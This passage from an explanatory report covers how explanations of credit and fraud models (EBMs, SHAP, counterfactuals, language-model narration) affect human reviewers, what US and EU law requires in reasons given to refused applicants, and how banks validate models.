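None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the version with the best result, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of a correct decision runs from about 0.8 to 1.7 times. If reviewers were right 70% of the time without an explanation, they could be right 66% to 80% of the time with one. A useful gain is therefore still possible, and the experiment included only five professionals, too few to show much about experts in particular.

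Three versions clearly made reviewers more confident in their decisions. The largest effect multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, which would raise a 50% chance of reporting strong confidence to 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The warning is reasonable, but greater confidence doesn't prove that reviewers accepted more wrong answers. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had little commercial reason to find that explanations don't help.

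The experiment also compared people's judgements with technical tests of the explanations. The SHAP version that did best on a deletion test was also the one reviewers were most likely to call confusing. A bank can use such tests to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but it has to ask its own staff whether the explanation is clear.

### Language models as narrators

A language model can describe a chart in words or answer questions about it, which might help the many people who misread the score axis. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person first decided alone, then saw a model's advice and could change their answer.

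Some participants could explore the advice on a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, partial dependence and counterfactuals. Others asked for the same explanations in a chat window, and in one version a language model wrote the replies. The chat improved people's understanding of the system a little and raised their trust in it. But people with either interface relied too much on the advice, following it when they should have rejected it, and the language model made this worse.

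He and colleagues suggest that both interfaces created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Fluent replies may strengthen the illusion by making an explanation sound more plausible. In this experiment, the language model increased readers' trust when they needed to be more critical.

An EBM is convenient to describe in words because each of its graphs is a table of numbers that software can pass to a language model as text. The bank can then check the language model's description against the table. For the invented applicant, a program could confirm that "heavy card use raised the risk most", since card use contributes +1.1 and the missed payment +0.8. It would be harder to catch "because the applicant is struggling to pay bills", a reason that isn't in the EBM but that a language model could easily add because it sounds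 likely.

Fixed templates avoid this problem. In the fraud experiment, a set rule turned the SHAP values directly into short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". These sentences are dull, but they can't contain an invented motive. A bank that prefers a language model should measure how often its sentences match the table, and whether staff who read them reject more or fewer wrong predictions.

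### What reduces misreading?

Giving people a tutorial is not enough to ensure that they read the charts correctly. Everyone in Kaur and colleagues' experiments had access to one, and most still couldn't explain the axes. There was no group without a tutorial, so we can't tell how much it helped. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave the model lower readiness ratings, which suggests that deeper training might work.

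*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports a similar problem from interviews with ten machine learning practitioners. Most could use an explanation tool to answer questions, but they struggled with background ideas such as the probability of an outcome before the model considers any features. For a lender, that probability is the 10% default rate behind the starting value of −2.2. A loan officer who doesn't know what the starting value means can't make sense of the bars that follow it.

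Teaching people about a model's weaknesses may be more useful than teaching them about its charts. A paper by He and colleagues cites Chiang and Yin, who found that a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. It also cites Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced over-reliance with "cognitive forcing", interface features that make people think before they accept advice. Cau and Spano note, however, that even people who enjoy hard thinking liked and trusted these features less than ordinary explanations.

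Asking staff to decide before they see the model's answer is a simple form of this. Deciding first may explain why seeing the coefficients did no harm in the third apartment experiment. But it isn't enough on its own, because everyone in the loan experiment with the chat window also decided first, and many still relied too much on the advice.

The warning about unusual apartments is backed by stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly chose who saw it. A lender could copy it by flagging applicants whose combination of features is rare in its past loans, such as a very high income with a very small card limit. The researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, but a lender's software would have to detect unusual applicants. If it flagged a third of applications, staff would soon ignore the warnings.

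A bank can test these changes on its own staff. It could take old applications with known errors, such as a missed payment that was the bank's mistake, and mix them with ordinary ones. It could then randomly choose which loan officers see explanations, warnings or neither, and count how many of the errors each group finds.

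## What reasons must a lender give a refused applicant, and can the tools supply them?

A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the main reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against lending discrimination, and Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules. In the EU, a refused applicant can instead ask for an explanation of how a lender or credit agency used their data. EBMs, SHAP and counterfactual tools can supply much of what both systems require, but an output that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

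### The American notice

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. It must also send this notice when it closes an existing customer's account or worsens the account's terms.

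The reasons must be specific. Under the regulation, quoted in BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action*, a lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling the invented applicant that their predicted default probability was 45% would therefore not be enough.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the regulation, requires accurate reasons but little detail. The lender must disclose every principal reason, and the reasons must describe factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence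 was too short. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

The reasons must also come from the stage of the process that the applicant failed. If the model approves someone and a loan officer then refuses them after reading the file, the notice must give the officer's reasons, not the model's. If the score falls into a grey band and an officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy.

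If an application is incomplete but the lender has enough information to decide and refuses, it can't give the missing information as the reason. This can cause a problem when a model scores blank fields. Suppose an EBM adds 0.9 to the log-odds of applicants with no income on file, and this is the largest contribution to a refusal. The lender must name the factor it scored, but it can't give the missing income as the reason. It would do better to ask for the applicant's income before scoring the application.

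A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose that it used a credit report. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. The lender must still give its own reasons, which may differ from these factors. For example, a short credit history may have lowered the applicant's score, while the lender refused them because of a missed payment.

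### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for it to understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that a lender may not tick the closest reason on the agency's sample-form checklist of common reasons if it isn't the real one.

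The second circular gave examples of reasons that would probably be too vague. One is "insufficient projected income" when an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future income. Another is "purchasing history" when a lender cuts a customer's card limit because of where they shop. The lender would likely have to name the type of shop or the goods.

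The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons didn't change, because it comes from the act and the regulation. The circulars were policy statements and never created legal requirements of their own. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, including one on disparate impact, and none concerns the reasons in these notices.

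The withdrawal removes the agency's stated view on cases like the profession example, so a lender could now argue more easily that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough. But if its model scored the profession and not the income, that argument conflicts with the official interpretation, which still requires lenders to state the factor actually scored. A lender would therefore be unwise to give vaguer reasons because of the withdrawal.

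States can add their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. If a bank refused an applicant because it had wrongly recorded a missed payment, being able to see and correct that record might help the applicant more than a list of reasons would.

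### Compared with whom?

An EBM gives a contribution for each feature, but a lender still has to decide which contributions count as principal reasons. The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with a group's average and pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. The group is either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum needed to pass.

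In a traditional scorecard more points mean less risk, while in the EBM a higher contribution means more risk. The lender therefore looks for the contributions that are furthest above the group's average. Suppose that each term averages zero across all applicants. For the second group, suppose the lender takes approved applicants with predicted default probabilities between 12% and 20%, whose contributions average 0.6 for card use, −0.1 for missed payments and 0 for income. Leaving out the pair term, the comparison gives:

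| Feature | Applicant's contribution | Difference from all applicants | Difference from those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | +1.1 | **+1.1** | +0.5 |
| Missed payment | +0.8 | +0.8 | **+0.9** |
| Income | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The main reason is card use in the first comparison and the missed payment in the second. Many people who just pass also use a lot of their card limit, but few have recently missed a payment, so the missed payment distinguishes this applicant from them more than card use does.

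The choice of comparison group hardly matters for the notice when a model has only three features, because both reasons fit on it, but with 60 features the choice can determine which four reasons the applicant sees. The law permits either group, so a lender could try both and keep the more convenient list. The lender should instead choose one group in advance and record the choice.

People who just passed seem the better comparison group for an applicant who wants to know what kept them from being approved, but there may be few of them. If the contributions for card use have a standard deviation of 0.5 among 25 such people, their average has a standard error of 0.1, which could easily change the order of two reasons with similar contributions. A wider band would include more people, but some of them would not be close to the cut-off.

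The comparison with all applicants needs a less obvious adjustment, because InterpretML centres each term on the training data, which usually contains only the people the lender accepted. Refused applicants tend to have heavier card use, so the average contribution of card use among all applicants is above zero. If the averages were 0.4 for card use and 0.05 for missed payments, the applicant's differences from them would be 0.7 and 0.75, and the missed payment would come first here too. An analyst who ranks the bars in an EBM's chart is comparing the applicant with past borrowers, who are neither of the two groups in the official interpretation. The lender can easily correct this by running old applications through the EBM and averaging each term.

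The lender must also decide how to report the pair term. SHAP would split the applicant's 0.3 equally between card use and the missed payment, which doesn't change the order in either comparison if the term averages zero in both groups. The lender could instead report the combination as a separate reason, such as "a recent missed payment while using most of your card limit". This more accurately describes what the model scored, and an applicant can understand it.

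Overlapping columns are more likely to spoil a notice. Suppose the lender's data has four columns measuring card use, each contributing about 0.28. The missed payment, at 0.8, would come first, and three of the card-use columns would fill the remaining places. The applicant would get the same reason three times and miss two others. The lender should add up the contributions of columns that share a reason before it ranks the reasons.

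### Reasons from a black box

Boosted trees don't have a score for each factor, so a lender can't apply the two official methods to them directly. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. That is hard to check for a black box, because the official methods produce no result to compare against.

SHAP is a natural extension of them. In an additive model without pair terms, the interventional SHAP value of feature j is

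φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference population

which is exactly the difference in the table above. If the reference population is all applicants, SHAP reproduces one official method, and if it is those who just passed, SHAP reproduces the other. A lender with boosted trees can use the same two reference populations and get values with a similar meaning. It would need the version of TreeSHAP that takes a background dataset.

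The type of SHAP value can also affect whether a notice is lawful. The official interpretation allows lenders to cite only factors that the system actually scored. Conditional SHAP values can give credit to columns the model doesn't use, so a lender that relied on them could send a notice with an unlawful reason. Interventional values give no credit to unused columns.

With KernelSHAP or LIME, sampling error can determine which feature is listed fourth on the notice, so the lender should increase the sample size until the order is stable. Different methods can also give different results, so the lender should choose one method and one set of settings before sending any notices.

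*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the research organisation FinRegLab and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested explanation tools on consumer lending models. It covered tools from seven technology companies and open-source methods, applied to models ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a refusal, even for complex models, but no tool was best at everything. This is encouraging for lenders that use black-box models. However, the study tested particular tools used by specialists, so a bank still has to test its own tool on its own model.

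Even with a correct list of features, a lender must still translate column names like "util_avg_3m" into reasons, and those reasons can easily be too vague. Circular 2023-03 quotes an example from Regulation B's appendix, in which a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". If an input is a supplier's "behaviour score", no translation will tell the applicant much.

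### What would have changed the decision?

Adverse action notices describe what counted against an applicant. Many applicants would rather know what would get them approved, and counterfactual explanations come closer to providing this information.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them for automated decisions in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their method looks for an altered applicant, x′, who is as similar as possible to the real one, x, but gets the desired output, y′. It minimises

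λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is small when the altered applicant's output is close to the target y′, and the second is small when few inputs have changed much. λ sets the balance between them, and the software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The distance d has to compare percentages, months and money. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the middle value, and add up the results. Suppose this is 20 percentage points for card use, ten months for the time since a missed payment, and 10,000 for income. The lender refuses anyone with log-odds above −1.39. Four changes would each have led to approval:

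| Change, with everything else the same | New log-odds | Default probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use falls from 90% to 60% | −1.40 | 19.8% | 1.5 |
| Missed payment is 24 months old instead of four | −1.42 | 19% | 2.0 |
| Card use falls from 90% to 40% | −1.80 | 14% | 2.5 |
| Income rises by 120,000 | −1.40 | 19.8% | 12.0 |

In the second row, a missed payment that is 24 months old counts the same as no missed payment. In the third row, card use contributes −0.2 and the pair contributes nothing, so the total is −2.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = −1.8. The last row uses an assumed drop of 0.1 in the log-odds for each extra 10,000 of income.

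The method would return the first row because it has the smallest distance, but distance doesn't measure effort. An applicant with savings could pay down the card today, while another might find it easier to wait 20 months. A tool such as DiCE lets people choose between these options.

The closest counterfactual is also the least reliable, because at 60% card use the applicant would pass by only 0.01. If the lender retrains its model or lowers its cut-off before they apply again, it could refuse them even though they did exactly what it suggested. Advice to reach 40% leaves more margin, but the letter should still state that it explains the past decision and doesn't guarantee approval next time.

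Some counterfactuals are no use to anyone. A search that treats every input as changeable might suggest becoming younger. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look only for changes that a person could make. They call the ability to obtain a better decision in this way recourse. For the lender's model, the problem is to find the cheapest set of changes, a:

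minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) ≤ −1.39 and a ∈ A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of changes possible for this person. It might allow a decrease in card use but not in age, and only an increase in the time since a missed payment. The lender has to specify these limits and how hard each change is, because loan records can't supply either.

This approach can also reveal that a person has no recourse. Suppose an EBM without pair terms adds 2.0 for a past bankruptcy. Another applicant with a bankruptcy already has −0.2 for income and −0.1 for a clean payment record, and can lower the contribution from card use to −0.3 at best. The lowest total they can reach is −2.2 + 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.8, a default probability of 31%. They cannot be approved until the bankruptcy no longer counts. A notice that lists card use as a reason is accurate, but the applicant may spend their savings paying down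 their cards and still be refused.

This search is simple with an EBM because the model stores its contributions in tables. If there are no pair terms, the lender can look up the lowest reachable contribution for each feature separately. With boosted trees, the lender has to try combinations of changes, and a quick search may miss the easiest combination or wrongly conclude that none would work.

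A single counterfactual wouldn't satisfy the American rules, which require a lender to give all the principal reasons for a refusal. "We would have approved you at 60% card use" leaves out the applicant's missed payment, which is one of those reasons. A lender can usefully add counterfactuals to the notice, but they can't replace it.

### Why a better score may not mean a safer borrower

A change that lowers the predicted risk may leave the real risk unchanged. Suppose default depends only on whether people have stable work, which the lender doesn't record. Half of those with unstable work default, compared with 10% of those with stable work. Among people like the invented applicant who use 90% of their card limit, seven in eight have unstable work, so 45% default. Among similar people who use 40% of their limit, one in ten has unstable work, so 14% default.

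The model is right about both groups. But if someone pays their card down from 90% to 40%, their job doesn't change. The model now gives them a 14% chance of default, although people like them still default 45% of the time. If 1,000 refused applicants followed this advice from the lender, the model would predict 140 defaults, and there would be about 450.

This example is extreme. Paying off expensive debt also lowers a person's monthly costs, which probably makes some people more likely to repay. The true effect may lie between no change and the change the model predicts. The lender can find out by following refused applicants who came back with lower card use and comparing their actual default rate with the predicted one. If they default much more often than predicted, the lender should stop suggesting this change, or stop treating it as a sign of lower risk when it is very recent.

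A counterfactual therefore describes the lender's decision correctly, but following it may not make the applicant more creditworthy. The lender can avoid this problem by writing only that it would have approved the application with those changes, not that the applicant would have been a safer borrower.

### A right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In two recent rulings, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained how this right applies to credit scores.

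The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency calculated people's scores, but its clients made the lending decisions, so it was unclear whether the agency had made an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, the Court ruled that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. In that case, the rules on automated decisions apply to the credit agency even though the lender decides whether to refuse the loan.

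The Court of Justice of the European Union issued the second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest.

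The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, contradicting the result that led to the refusal. An Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling considered the existing one sufficient. Another Austrian court then asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

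The Court of Justice chose a different standard. It ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and show which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must give this explanation even if its model is complex.

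An EBM's tables resemble the expert's list, with a value for each factor and the intervals at which that value changes. So a lender that sent an applicant all its tables would probably not meet the Court's standard, even though the tables are the model. Someone would still have to turn them into a short explanation.

A SHAP chart would probably fail for a similar reason, since even data scientists often misread such charts. A plain sentence based on the same values could pass if it accurately described how the model used the applicant's data. The wording "actually applied" makes faithfulness a legal matter, so a post-hoc explanation that named the wrong feature could be a legal problem as well as unhelpful.

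The Court also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which sounds much like a counterfactual. That decision is up to the national court, so lenders have no guarantee that a counterfactual will be enough. A single counterfactual might also be too little, because "You would have passed at 60% card use" doesn't show that the model also used income. The table of four changes above, together with a list of the data the lender used, would be a safer answer.

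A company has no general right to withhold an explanation on trade secret grounds. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austria had a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR. A bank that buys a model in the EU should therefore make sure its contract gives it access to the information it may have to disclose.

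### The newer European rules

The GDPR right to an explanation applies mainly to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer really considers each case and is free to disagree with the model, the lender may be able to argue that the right doesn't apply. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, reproduced by the legal-text website Lawplayer, is wider and applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can then ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment (including the logic and risks of the automated processing) and a review of the decision. They can also give their own view.

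EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national laws based on the directive, and the rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). The explanation has to cover the whole assessment, so a list of the top four features may not be enough. A lender could show how the features combined into a score, where the cut-off was and what part the loan officer played. An EBM makes it easier to show how the features combined, because the score is a sum. The review also requires someone with the authority to change the decision and the time to look at the file, which no explanation tool can provide.

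When a lender bases a significant decision on certain high-risk AI systems, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives the person affected the right to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. These systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so in consumer lending it may add little to the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

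The right in Article 86 may not take effect on the same date as the main duties for high-risk systems, because it is in a different chapter of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the act, postpones many of the duties for these systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For systems that assess creditworthiness, the date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A lender should check the amended act to see whether the Article 86 right has also been postponed.

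### One letter for both systems

A lender that works in both the US and the EU could write one letter and take each part from a different source. For the invented applicant, it might look like this:

| Text of the letter | Where the lender gets it | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| We refused your application mainly because you missed a payment four months ago and are using most of your card limit. | EBM terms or interventional SHAP values, compared with people who just passed | US notice |
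| We used these facts: card use of 90%, a missed payment four months ago and income of 45,000. | The model's inputs | GDPR and Colorado |
| With card use of 40% and everything else the same, we would have approved you. | A query to the model | GDPR |
| If any of this is wrong, or we should know something else, tell us and a member of staff will review the decision. | The lender's own procedures | GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive and Colorado |

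The first sentence gives more detail than US law requires, since "missed payment" and "card use" would be enough, but the extra detail makes the reasons easier to check. Before sending the letter, the lender can test the third sentence by entering 40% into the model. The wording still needs a lawyer's review, because the courts have not settled how detailed these explanations must be.

The second sentence is short only because this model has three features. A lender whose model has 300 features would have to list 300 facts in Colorado, where customers must be able to see all the data that the AI used against them. In the EU, that list might not count as concise, so the lender would need a summary with the full data attached. With an EBM of ten features, the whole list would fit on the first page.

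## How do banks and supervisors use these tools to check a model?

A refusal letter can accurately explain a model's decision even when the model is wrong. A bank's validators look for such models before and after the bank starts using them. Their job is to limit model risk, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines as the potential for a model to have adverse financial consequences, for example through decisions based on its output.

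Model risk depends on both the model and its use. If the lender uses its EBM to decide 100,000 loans a year, an error in the card-use curve does far more harm than if it used the same EBM to choose who gets a brochure. A sound model can also be risky when used for a different product, such as when the lender applies an EBM trained on credit card customers to mortgages.

The guidance's term for good checking is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get the model changed. Explanation software helps only with finding the faults. It doesn't make a validator independent if their bonus depends on the launch date, or give them standing if the head of lending can ignore their objections.

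### The guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which together supervise US banks, issued revised guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had set the pattern for model validation in American banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

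The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank with unusual exposure to model risk, such as one that approves all its loans with boosted trees. The guidance covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and generative AI. A scorecard only involves adding points, but those points come from a statistical model, so the guidance probably covers it.

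The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. It said they were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess that use.

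Validators use explanation tools in the "conceptual soundness" part of a validation, which examines a model's design, assumptions and data. A validator can assess the theory behind some models, but boosted trees aren't based on a theory of why people default. In such cases, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. They don't name a method or say how good an explanation must be.

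The withdrawn OCC booklet was more direct, telling banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). It still makes sense for validators to ask this.

The same paper compares guidance from other countries. The UK's equivalent is SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority issued in May 2023. It lists lack of explainability as a factor in a model's complexity, which can raise the model's risk rating and lead to closer checks. It also expects banks to tell a model's users about its limitations. Canada's supervisor went further in its November 2023 draft of guideline E-23, which required validators to make sure a model's stakeholders could understand it, a requirement the American text does not include.

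### A validation, step by step

Suppose the lender wants to replace its EBM with boosted trees, and a validator has to decide whether they are fit for use.

The validator can start by comparing each feature's effect with what the bank knows about credit. For boosted trees, this means drawing accumulated local effects (ALE) curves, while an EBM has its own curves that the validator can read directly. A credit officer should sketch the expected curves before seeing the real ones, because the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiments readily made up reasons for whatever a chart showed.

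Suppose the officer expects risk to fall steadily as income rises, but the curve jumps upwards at 30,000. The validator might discover that the bank once had a minimum income of 30,000 and made exceptions only for people whom a branch manager knew well. These hand-picked borrowers make incomes just below 30,000 look safe. But the comparison can't catch an error that leaves the curve looking plausible. If staff had entered many incomes inaccurately, the curve might be too flat but still fall smoothly, as the officer expects.

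The next check is for leaked inputs, which are columns that contain information from after the lending decision. Suppose the table of past loans has a column recording whether the collections team phoned the borrower. The team phoned 90% of the borrowers who defaulted and 1% of the others, so this column alone has an AUC of 0.945, far above the 0.67 to 0.79 of the credit models in the earlier comparison. But the column is empty for every new applicant, so a model trained on it would lose most of its apparent accuracy in use.

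A global ranking of features would put this column at the top, where the validator could hardly miss it. Weaker leaks are harder to find. If staff update phone numbers mainly when they chase late payments, "months since last change of phone number" also includes some information from after the application, but it might rank thirtieth. To catch it, the validator has to check when the bank recorded each value and whether the bank could have known that value on the day of the application. An explanation tool can help the validator choose which columns to check first, but it doesn't show when their values became available.

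A model can also do well on average but badly for one group. To find such groups, the validator can fit a small decision tree to the model's errors on loans that the developers never used. Suppose the tree picks out 400 self-employed borrowers with recent accounts. The model gave each of them a 10% chance of default, so about 40 should have defaulted, but 64 did. If the 10% estimate were right, the number of defaults would usually be between about 28 and 52, so the model probably underestimates this group's risk.

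PiML, the package by Sudjianto and colleagues, automates this search. An automatic search tests so many groups that some will look weak by chance. Even if the model had no real weakness in any of 200 groups, about ten would show a gap of more than two standard deviations. The validator should therefore confirm any weak group on a fresh set of loans. The search also can't find groups that the lender has always refused, because it has no loans from them to test, or groups that differ in something the lender never recorded.

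The validator then tests whether the model is stable. They train it on older loans and test it on newer ones, checking the AUC and how closely predicted default rates match actual ones. They also make small random changes to the inputs. If an extra 500 of income moves someone from a 19% chance of default to 23%, the model has probably fitted noise, and an applicant near the cut-off could be refused because of a rounding difference.

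After launch, the bank has to wait a year or more for defaults, but it can watch the applicants at once. Many lenders use the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of the original population in band i, and aᵢ is the share of current applicants. Suppose 60% of the original borrowers used up to half of their card limit, 25% used between 50% and 80%, and 15% used more than 80%. Among new applicants, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. The index is 0.018 + 0 + 0.051, or about 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, a shift below 0.1 is minor, yet the share using more than 80% of their limit has risen by two-thirds. A validator who looks only at the index would miss this change, which is important to the lender.

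The index also measures only who applies. If a rise in interest rates makes heavy card users default twice as often as before, the mix of applicants may stay the same while the model underestimates their risk. Once enough loans have defaulted, the validator can fit one EBM to each year's loans and compare the curves. If the contribution of 90% card use was 1.1 in one year and 1.7 in the next, and the error bars are narrow, the relationship between card use and default has probably changed. None of these tests can show how the model will behave in a recession if the records don't include one.

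Finally, the validator fits an EBM to the same data as the trees and compares the two. It is better if the validator fits this EBM independently, because a developer who wants approval for the trees has little reason to tune the EBM well. Suppose each model rejects the 2,000 loans it rates riskiest out of 10,000 past loans, and they agree on 1,700. Of the 300 that only the trees reject, 75 defaulted, compared with 60 of the 300 that only the EBM rejects. The trees would have avoided 15 more defaults, but the standard error of that difference is about 10, so it could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many loans and the same proportions, the difference would be 150 with a standard error of about 32, and the trees would clearly be better.

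The 600 loans on which the models disagree are also worth reading one by one. They may share a combination of three features that the EBM can't represent, or a quirk of the data that only the trees have learned. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both models make, such as treating a missing income as a sign of low risk because the missing incomes in the training records belonged to trusted customers.

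### Models from suppliers

Many banks buy models that they can't see inside. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold the code, data or method, but they still expect the bank to understand the model, including its design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results.

Supervisors differ on what a bank should do when it can't fully understand a supplier's model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on benchmarking. Japan's guidelines accept that validators may have to work with the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. A bank that doesn't fully understand a supplier's model must not consider it fit for purpose.

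How much a bank can learn about a supplier's model without seeing inside it depends on what data the bank can submit. If the supplier scores any row the bank sends, the validator can run Morris analysis, draw ALE curves and test small changes, just as with the bank's own tree models. But a credit agency's score may use the agency's own records, which the bank can't alter. The validator then can't test what the score would be if a borrower used 30% of their card limit, and can only compare the scores with whether borrowers later repaid.

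The bank can also train an EBM to predict the supplier's score from the bank's own data. If the EBM reproduces the score almost exactly, its curves show roughly how the score behaves for the bank's customers. If the EBM leaves a third of the variation unexplained, the supplier is probably using information that the bank doesn't have, or combining features in ways that an EBM can't. Even a close match doesn't show which columns the supplier uses, because correlated columns can replace one another.

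Suppliers' accuracy figures need a separate check. A supplier may have trained its model on shared industry records that include the bank's past loans, in which case testing the model on those loans will overstate its accuracy. The validator should use loans made after the supplier finished the model. Suppliers also change their models, sometimes without telling every customer. A bank can detect this by submitting the same 1,000 invented applicants every month. If their scores change, the supplier has changed something. The test doesn't show what changed, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes.

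### Should banks be allowed to use models they can't explain?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote *Managing explanations* for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, but they do not speak for the BIS. They argue that existing guidance on model risk is poorly suited to complex models and that supervisors should sometimes accept a model that falls short on explainability.

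Most of the reviewed guidelines don't mention explainability, but many of the duties they set depend on it. Directors must understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them. Developers must document the theory, assumptions and limitations, and validators must judge whether the design is sound. It is hard to do any of this for a neural network whose thousands of parameters interact. Banks must also follow set procedures when they change a model, but it is unclear what counts as a change when a model updates itself on new data.

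Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also find it "somewhat ironic" that a model's complexity raises its risk rating, so the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. This seems less of a flaw than they suggest, because a bank should look hardest at the models it understands least, as long as the rules leave it some way to comply.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't think SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations solve the problem of explaining complex models. These methods can misrepresent how the model works, change drastically after a small change in the data, and fail to hold for a wider population. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible. But the methods help people work with models too large to follow, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors might require several of them together.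 Counterfactuals may suit customers, while validators need methods that describe the whole model. Using several methods is reasonable if each is used to answer a different question, but agreement between them doesn't prove they are right.

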